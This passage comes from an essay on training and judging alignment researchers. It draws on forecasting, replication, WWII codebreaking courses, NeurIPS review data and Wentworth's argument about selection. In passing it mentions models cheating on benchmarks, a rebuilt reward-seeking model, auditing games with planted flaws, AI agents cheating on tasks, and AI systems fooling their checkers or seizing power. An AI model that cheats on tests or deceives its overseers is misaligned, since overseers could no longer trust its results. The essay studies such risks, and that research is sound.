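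If expertise in alignment is fractionated, as it is in auditing, people could become expert at the experiments but remain beginners at the overall assessment. Their success with the experiments could then make them, and others, too confident in their overall assessments. In Kahneman and Klein's example, financial analysts may be skilled at judging a company's prospects but not at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

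According to Larrick and Feiler, one of the main findings about expertise is that superior performance in one field rarely transfers to another. A physicist's habits of careful measurement would probably help with alignment experiments, since the tasks are similar. There is less reason to expect a physicist's instinct for promising theories to work on AI models, because that instinct came from years of seeing which physics theories survived.

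### Research taste

Researchers often use "taste" to mean the ability to choose good problems and promising experiments, and to sense which results are wrong. Bowkis and colleagues describe a closely related task, deciding which directions a body of research should take. This includes judging whether the field is considering a broad enough range of possibilities, and they list it among the important alignment tasks that are hard to supervise.

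Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of AI models, has mentored many newcomers. In a 2025 essay on research taste, he explains that people learn some research skills faster than others because the feedback comes sooner. A programmer can find out in minutes whether code runs, but someone who chooses a research problem may wait months to find out whether it was a good choice, and by then so much else has happened that the lesson is unclear. Nanda therefore advises newcomers to learn the skills with quick feedback first.

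He also suggests a way to speed up the slow part. The newcomer predicts which experiment a mentor will recommend next, then asks the mentor. The answer comes in seconds, and if the prediction is wrong, the newcomer can ask why. A newcomer who does this five times a week could collect the earlier example's 36 answers in about seven weeks instead of nine years.

However, students who check their predictions against a mentor's answers learn only whether they agree with the mentor, which is fine if the mentor has good judgement. In chess, weaker players can recognise that a champion's move is good once someone explains it, and the game soon confirms it. But experienced alignment researchers disagree about which work is valuable, so students of different mentors could each become very good at predicting opposite answers.

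Mentors may also find it hard to explain their own judgement. Larrick and Feiler say that as a skill becomes automatic, experts become less aware of the steps and may become worse teachers. It might help to interview senior researchers as the nurses were interviewed, by taking them through particular decisions and asking what they noticed. But the interviewers knew that the nurses' hunches were worth recording because blood tests had confirmed them. No comparable test exists yet for judgements about how a future AI system will behave.

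*TasteVal*, by Jaffe and Sherburn (October 2026), attempts to measure part of research taste. Its eight open-ended AI research tasks separate choosing experiments from running them. A person or model designs each experiment and draws the conclusions, while the same coding agent runs everything. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

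That shows at least some of taste is a skill that people can measure and models can acquire, which makes it hard to argue that only long human experience can produce it. But someone had already chosen the tasks and decided what would count as progress on them. An alignment researcher with excellent taste in this sense would waste few experiments on a given problem, but might still spend a year on one that didn't matter.

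### Practising without an answer key

Newcomers can create some feedback for themselves by writing down a probability for each result before they see it. The Brier score, a common way to score such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

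The score rewards honesty. If an event really has probability p and someone forecasts q, the average cost is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term comes from the event's uncertainty and can't be avoided, while the first is zero only when q equals p. For an event with an 80% chance, an honest forecast of 0.8 has an average penalty of 0.16. The penalty rises to 0.20 for a forecast of certainty and 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5. Doctors who gave 88% to patients with a 20% chance of pneumonia would have an average penalty of about 0.62, compared with 0.16 if they had said 20%.

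Making forecasts trains researchers to know how sure they should be, and it stops them from deciding afterwards that they had expected the result. But they can get a good score by predicting only easy things. Someone who gives 95% to events that happen 95% of the time gets a Brier score of about 0.05, where 0 is perfect, and may have learned nothing useful. Comparing several people's forecasts of the same experiments helps correct for this.

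Forecasts also show when old lessons have stopped working. Because the line about a benchmark had barely affected Claude Fable 5.1 in peralice's tests, a researcher might have given an 80% chance that it would cut Fable 5.2's cheating by less than a quarter. The line cut cheating by about four-fifths, so the forecast would have had a squared error of 0.64. The researcher would have learned something about how quickly models change, but only because somebody could safely run the experiment. A forecast about what a model will do with a real chance to seize power can't be scored in time to help.

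Newcomers can get feedback sooner by working through finished projects whose results they haven't seen. A mentor gives the newcomer the question and the information available at the start. The newcomer chooses an experiment and predicts the outcome, and the mentor then reveals what the original team found. This is a good way to practise choosing experiments and interpreting results, and a student might work through twenty cases in the time a new project takes.

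Researchers publish the old projects that worked, though, so a student who trains on them could come to expect clear results too often. The mentor can also record results only for experiments the original team ran. If the student proposes a better one, the mentor can't say how it would have turned out, just as employers never find out how well rejected applicants would have done. Mentors could reduce both problems by including failed projects and rerunning the cheaper experiments.

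Replication is slower but tests more practical skills. The newcomer repeats a published experiment and checks whether the result appears again. If it doesn't, either the newcomer or the original team may have made a mistake, and looking for it teaches a lot about how experiments go wrong. A successful replication can also lead to new work, as when Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the reward-seeking model from the 2025 auditing game and released it for others to study. But a newcomer who knows the expected answer may stop looking for errors as soon as it appears. Even a perfect replication doesn't show whether the original researchers were right about what their result means for more capable models.

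Planted flaws, as in the auditing games, let people practise investigations that have a definite answer. Newcomers could learn how often they miss problems and, if some of the models are harmless, how often they raise false alarms. This practice helps people find the kinds of flaws that someone has thought to plant, but it gives no feedback on other kinds.

All these exercises need someone who already knows the answer or can find it out safely. Researchers who train on them to prepare for judging dangerous future systems have to hope that the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues discuss the same hope for AI agents, which developers could train on tasks that are easier to supervise. They point out that developers would then have to predict how well the training carries over, since nobody could score the agents on the hard tasks directly.

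Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, an exercise that doesn't require knowing the right answer. A team that has settled on a plan imagines that the plan has been a disaster, and each member takes two minutes to write down why. People seem to think of more objections when they treat the failure as certain, and the exercise makes it acceptable to voice doubts they might otherwise keep quiet. An alignment team could do this with a safety assessment before anyone relied on it. Newcomers would get practice in finding weak points in an argument, though the team still wouldn't know whether the disasters it imagined were the likely ones.

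## How newcomers are judged with and without an answer key

Recruiters have to decide which newcomers' work to trust, and without an answer key they rely largely on opinion. The American codebreaking services of the Second World War had an easier job because they could send problems with known solutions to students they had never met. The teachers didn't need to have broken a cipher themselves.

### Twelve lessons by post

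In September 1941, Rear Admiral Leigh Noyes of the US Navy asked the president of Radcliffe College to pick students for training in codebreaking. Other women's colleges soon joined. According to Far Outliers' *The 1941 Boom in U.S. Codebreaking Jobs* (2021), an extract from Liza Mundy's book *Code Girls*, the Navy assured instructors in a guide that they needed no experience because they would receive a "gouge", meaning the answers.

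At Smith College, a zoologist and a botanist ran the evening classes. They handed out 12 lessons in order, checked that students had completed the work, and sent it to the Navy (Pell, *When We Went to War*, 2019). An astronomer and a professor of Greek supervised the course at Wellesley (Wellesley College, *Clandestine Classes, Classified Homework, and Oaths of Secrecy*, 2018). The Navy could therefore open a class wherever it found a careful teacher, without taking an experienced codebreaker away from real messages.

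The mathematician Chris Christensen has put an undated version of the course online. It begins with the mechanics of English, goes on to ciphers that replace or rearrange letters, and ends with messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. A separate file gives the solutions to all 12 assignments.

Most students who began such courses seem to have finished them. In 1941 the Navy tried a correspondence course on 25 officers' wives, and an instructor reviewed their progress weekly. The U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association's *U.S. Navy "Code Girls" in World War II* reports that 21 finished in three months. After Pearl Harbor they volunteered for codebreaking, translation and censorship work, at first in their spare time. Smith College invited 65 students early in 1942. More than half asked for an interview, and 24 had graduated from the course by that summer. The Navy then asked for as many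 more as Smith could send.

The Army recruited the same way. Winthrop University, then Winthrop College in South Carolina, reports that 34 students took its cryptology course in 1943 and that the Army's Signal Corps offered jobs to 33 of them. The college kept no class roll, so nobody knows how many women took the course before it ended in 1945.

An offer rate of 97% reflects the Army's need for people more than the course's ability to separate good students from weak ones. The colleges had also done much of the sorting beforehand, since most of the women the Navy invited in 1941 were in the top tenth of their class. The courses gave the services a cheap way to find out whether a promising student could do this particular kind of work, and let the student find out whether she could do it and wanted to.

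### How to mark a cipher

The U.S. Army's *Military Cryptanalysis, Part I* (1936) shows what such a student had to do. The correspondence course had ten lessons, each worth 100 points, and the Army expected it to take about 41 hours. The first lesson included scrambled words in military messages, such as "Am CEEGIINRV heavy EFIR", where the student had to write "receiving" and "fire". The second gave three radio stations' faulty copies of the same enemy message, and students earned 20 points for working out what the enemy had sent. In the third, solving a single cryptogram earned 60 points, and naming its key earned ten more.

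A short problem from the Army Security Agency's *Military Cryptanalysis, Part I* (1947), a post-war version of the course, shows why the marking was so easy. The cipher text is QHHYL YDWQJ JMEFC. Moving every letter back 16 places in the alphabet turns Q into A, H into R, and the whole message into ARRIVING AT TWO PM. The other 25 shifts give nonsense, so both the student who found the message and the marker knew at once that it was right.

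Some of the marking took more judgement. The U.S. Army's *Solutions*, a 1943 answer key for a more elementary course, lists the points for each answer and warns staff to keep it away from students who haven't finished the lesson. In one lesson, half the points went to careful lettering and general neatness. This was sensible, because a badly written letter could make a message unreadable, but two markers could disagree about how neat the work was.

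By 1947 students also had to hand in their worksheets and explain each step. A correct message proved that the student had found the answer, and the worksheet helped show whether the method would work on another message. The Army Security Agency asked students to record their hours but set no time limit, so a slow student could score as well as a quick one.

### What the tests left out

The Navy cared most about a recruit's integrity, which solving cryptograms could not show. *Sharing the Burden* (Wilcox 1998), a history of women in wartime codebreaking, quotes Captain Laurance Safford of OP-20-G, who wrote that "individual qualifications are of secondary concern" until a recruit's integrity was certain. The services could teach codebreaking to people they trusted, but would not employ anyone they distrusted, however skilled. They investigated everybody's background, which delayed hiring.

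The tests also covered only part of the work. Far Outliers' *U.S. Army vs. Navy Codebreaker Recruitment* (2021), another extract from *Code Girls*, describes how codebreakers depended on good memories, orderly files and colleagues who shared what they noticed. The Navy hired librarians to sort heaps of unfiled messages. Hundreds of its posts needed no training in cryptanalysis. The women who ran its bombes in Washington had to cope with noise, heat and night shifts.

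Every problem in a course could be solved with the methods taught in that lesson, but codebreakers facing a new enemy cipher had no such assurance. An Army team spent 18 months on Purple, the Japanese diplomatic cipher, before Genevieve Grotjan noticed a crucial pattern in September 1940. A 41-hour course could show that someone was ready to join a team like hers, but it could hardly have shown in advance who would see the pattern.

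People solving old ciphers in 2026 have also had a clear way to check their answers. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, describes how general-purpose AI models helped people solve dozens of historical ciphers that autumn. Carter Church, a 27-year-old engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to read an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. He needed to learn "very little" about codebreaking or the period, and then asked Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, to verify the result. Tomokiyo could judge the solution by whether it made the letter readable, whatever Church's credentials were. The historian Benjamin Breen argues in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026) that AI models do best on problems where people can clearly prove or disprove a solution.

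Church's success also shows how AI has weakened the old kind of test. In 1942, a student who sent in the right message had probably worked it out herself, unless somebody had given her the answers. In 2026, an employer can still tell whether a solution is right, but can infer little from it about the skill of the person who submitted it. That doesn't matter if the employer only wants old letters read, but an employer looking for good codebreakers would have to watch them work.

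### What replaces the answer key

The post-war Army course warned students about relying on a proxy. It taught them a statistic that helps to show whether a cipher uses a single alphabet. For each letter that appears f times, the student works out f × (f − 1), then adds up the results. Ordinary language scores high because it uses some letters much more than others. But "A quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" scores only 20, compared with about 70 for typical English of that length and 41 for random letters. A student who relied on the statistic would conclude that this sentence can't be English, even though anyone reading it can see that it is.

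People who judge alignment researchers also use proxies, but they often have nothing like a readable decrypted message to show when those proxies are wrong. They can test programming skill directly, but to judge whether a newcomer chooses useful problems and draws sound conclusions, they rely mostly on mentors, publications, references and funders' decisions.

A mentor is usually the best judge of a newcomer, because after several weeks the mentor knows how the newcomer reacts when an experiment fails and whether they admit mistakes. But the mentor often chose the project, so a newcomer who carries it out well will impress the mentor even if the whole approach is a dead end.

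Reviewers of a publication see less of the newcomer but may be more independent. They can check whether the experiments support the stated result, but they have to guess how much the result matters for more capable models. Funders often have to decide from a proposal, a list of publications and a few references, which are other people's opinions.

These signs are not always separate evidence. Suppose a newcomer has a paper, a strong reference and a grant. The same mentor may have chosen the paper's question, written the reference and persuaded the funder. An employer who treats these as three recommendations would then be counting one person's opinion three times.

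### The same papers before two committees

Computer scientists have measured how much expert reviewers agree at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, where alignment researchers also publish. In 2014 Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the conference's reviewing, had two separate committees review the same 166 papers. In 2021 their successors, Alina Beygelzimer, Yann Dauphin, Percy Liang and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, repeated the experiment with 882 papers.

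| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees reviewed | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement expected if both had chosen at random | about 35% | about 35% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | about 57% | about 51% |

The two committees accepted somewhat under a quarter of the papers, so agreeing to reject many was easy. They agreed more often than they would have by chance, but a paper that one committee accepted had only about an even chance of being accepted by the other. A newcomer whose career depends on one such decision could easily be lucky or unlucky.

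These figures measure agreement, and nobody knows which committee was right when they differed. Cortes and Lawrence later counted citations of the 2014 papers. Among accepted papers, they found no relationship between reviewers' scores and later citations. Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to receive more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations are also only a proxy for quality, since researchers cite fashionable work too, but the result suggests that employers can trust an initial screening more than a ranking of the best candidates.

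### How many opinions are enough

An employer can improve on one unreliable opinion by averaging several. Suppose each judge's score combines a part that all the judges share with a random error of the judge's own. The reliability of a single score, r, is the share of its variation that comes from the common part. Averaging the scores of k independent judges leaves the common part unchanged and divides the variance of the errors by k. The reliability of the average is therefore

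r ÷ (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r).

If r is 0.3, the result for ten judges is 3 ÷ 3.7, or about 0.81. The NeurIPS results suggest that 0.3 is a reasonable figure to try. Agreement between the two committees was about a quarter of the way from random to perfect in 2014, and about a third of the way in 2021. That is not quite the same measure as r. A committee's decision also combines several people's views, so a single reviewer could well be less reliable.

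Having ten judges assess each of Winthrop's 34 students would have taken 340 assessments. If each took a senior researcher two hours, that would be 680 hours, or 17 weeks of full-time work. The judges would also have to score candidates before discussing them, because if they all followed the first confident speaker, the average would reflect only that person's opinion.

A more serious limitation of the formula is that the part of the scores that the judges share may not be the candidate's real ability. All ten judges might be impressed by people who talk fluently about the field's current ideas. If half of the shared part were ability and half were this bias, two judges would agree as often as before, so comparing their scores would not reveal the problem.

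| Number of judges | Reliability of their average | Share of variation that reflects ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.49 |

With a hundred judges, the scores would be almost perfectly consistent, but half of what they measured would be fluency. Adding more judges of the same kind could never raise the last column above 0.50. Judges from a different school of thought might help if they don't share the bias. Any task that tests ability directly would also help.

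### Wentworth's argument about selection

John Wentworth thinks the alignment field has been selecting the wrong work for years. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he compares most alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. He takes this as given rather than trying to prove it, and tries to explain how it could happen.

He gives the example of two new graduates, Alice and Bob, who each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when it could fool the people checking it. She comes to understand why the problem is hard, sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge. He produces some small but tangible results, feels encouraged and gets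 more funding. Everyone can see Bob's results, even though it is hard to measure whether they make AI safer.

Renewing only the people who get results can shift a field toward easier problems, even if funders don't prefer those problems. Suppose 20 newcomers work on a hard central problem and 80 on easier ones. After a year, 10% of the first group and 60% of the second have results, and funders renew only those people. That leaves two people on the hard problem and 48 on the easier ones, so the hard problem's share of the field drops from 20% to 4%. After another year at the same rates, it would be below 1%.

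Rapid growth could make this worse, since about half the people in a field that doubles every year are in their first year. These newcomers would learn what counts as good work from those who had kept their funding.

Wentworth thinks convenient theories have a similar advantage. He imagines the head of an AI company who consults two clever safety thinkers. One believes alignment is very hard and incompatible with racing to build powerful AI. The other's views leave some room for racing, so the company adopts a version of them. A persuasive adviser with acceptable views can therefore gain influence before anyone knows whether those views are true. If a codebreaker at Bletchley had given commanders a welcome but false answer about a key, the next message would have decrypted to gibberish.

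He also thinks newcomers turn away from hard problems even when funders don't pressure them to. They see no way to start, so they add a simplifying assumption or decide that easier work will be useful somehow. To address this, he proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate and letting them form a community mostly separate from the present field. He reports that such people often see right away how to start on the central problems.

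That is close to what Britain and the United States did for radar, and more hopeful about outsiders than Yudkowsky's view. But Wentworth's test of a good recruit has no answer key either. Someone who sees a way to approach a problem may be wrong about where that approach leads, as Bletchley's Research Section was with the Tunny machine.

### Replies to the argument

Wentworth concedes that easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. Bob's project might produce a tool that somebody later needs for Alice's problem. Funders could also stop penalising people like Alice. If she explained clearly why several approaches fail, others could check her reasoning and avoid wasting months on the same approaches.

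Much alignment research is experimental, and other people can repeat it. If Bob says that a training method reduces deception, another team can try the method on a different model with tests he has never seen. If the replication fails, that counts against his claim however well he argues for it. Over time, funders could learn whose results replicate, which is better evidence than a list of publications. But replication is better at catching careless and dishonest work than unimportant work.

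NeurIPS received more than five times as many papers in 2021 as in 2014, and when two committees reviewed the same papers, they agreed at least as well as in 2014. This suggests that a field can take in many newcomers without its standards collapsing. However, machine learning has benchmarks that help reviewers agree, and two committees can also agree because they favor the same fashionable ideas.

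Other sciences also judge newcomers long before anyone knows whether their theories are true. A doctoral examiner can ask whether a student considered other explanations, measured carefully and drew a conclusion no stronger than the evidence supports. Alignment researchers can ask the same questions about a newcomer's work. These habits make a scientist more likely to be right, and examiners can recognise them without knowing the answer.

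A field's checks don't always protect it from a shared mistake, such as physicists' belief in the aether, and alignment researchers may have much less time to discover their own.

### Which work to give to newcomers

Carlsmith orders alignment research by how people can check the results, from raising a score, through ordinary experiments, to conceptual work. This ordering can help an organisation that has to place many newcomers quickly. The amount of original thinking behind a result doesn't affect where it falls. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith doesn't class it as conceptual research in this sense, because physicists could test it with mathematics and observation.

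| Kind of work | A first task for a newcomer | How to judge the result |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a score | Reduce a known kind of cheating in a small model | Run a hidden test and look for shortcuts |
| Ordinary experiments | Repeat a published study on a different model | Have a competent researcher check the code and the conclusions |
| Conceptual work | Look for errors in an argument that a model is safe | Have senior researchers assess each objection |

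Organisers could give score-raising tasks to hundreds of strangers on the first day and rank them within a week, much as the Navy ranked its students. But AI agents already beat human researchers at several such tasks, so an organisation may least need newcomers for the work on which they are easiest to judge. Applicants could also hand the task to an AI model, as Church did with Napoleon's cipher. If the organisers watch for it, the task might still show how well somebody can direct AI agents and catch them cheating, which is a useful skill.

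Experiments take longer to judge, but the judge doesn't always have to be one of the most senior people. A newcomer who repeats a study will often find that something doesn't match the original, and a competent supervisor can see whether the newcomer tracks down the cause. Auditing games offer a stricter test, because the organisers know which models have a planted flaw.

The scarce skill in alignment research is judging questions such as whether ten studies share a hidden assumption, whether a result on small models will hold for a large one, and how much evidence would justify releasing a system. Experienced researchers disagree about these questions, so an organisation can't just ask one of them to mark a newcomer's answers.

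Newcomers can still help with questions that have no answer key by looking for faults. If a newcomer says that two supposedly independent studies used the same unreliable measure, a senior researcher can check by reading the studies, but there is no comparable way to check a claim that a whole argument is sound. Similarly, it is easier to confirm that someone has broken a cipher than to confirm that a cipher is secure. Organisers could also plant known errors in a safety argument and count how many each newcomer finds.

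Asking many newcomers to write the safety arguments themselves is riskier. Suppose each newcomer writes one argument a month, and 40% of the arguments have a serious flaw. Five senior reviewers can each read four a month, and they discard 70% of the flawed ones they read.

| | 10 newcomers | 60 newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments written | 10 | 60 |
| Arguments with a serious flaw | 4 | 24 |
| Arguments that reviewers read | 10 | 20 |
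| Flawed arguments that they catch | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Flawed arguments that remain | 1.2 | 18.4 |
| Flawed share of all that remain | 17% | 34% |

The larger group also produces 36 sound arguments instead of six. That might justify the additional bad ones in a field where people can discover and drop them later. But a safety assessment may need every argument it relies on to be right. If it uses five of the remaining arguments, chosen at random, the chance that all five are sound is about 40% with the smaller group and about 13% with the larger one.

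These numbers are invented. Fewer flawed arguments would remain if newcomers made fewer mistakes or AI systems could reliably do some of the reviewing. More would remain if the senior researchers had to give up reviewing time to train the newcomers. If training 60 people halved the number of arguments the reviewers could read, about 21 flawed arguments would remain each month.

When Bletchley hired more people to suggest keys, it could also hire more clerks to test them, but an alignment organisation can't add senior reviewers as quickly. It would do better to have only as many people writing safety arguments as its reviewers can keep up with, and to start most newcomers on experiments, audits and searching for errors.
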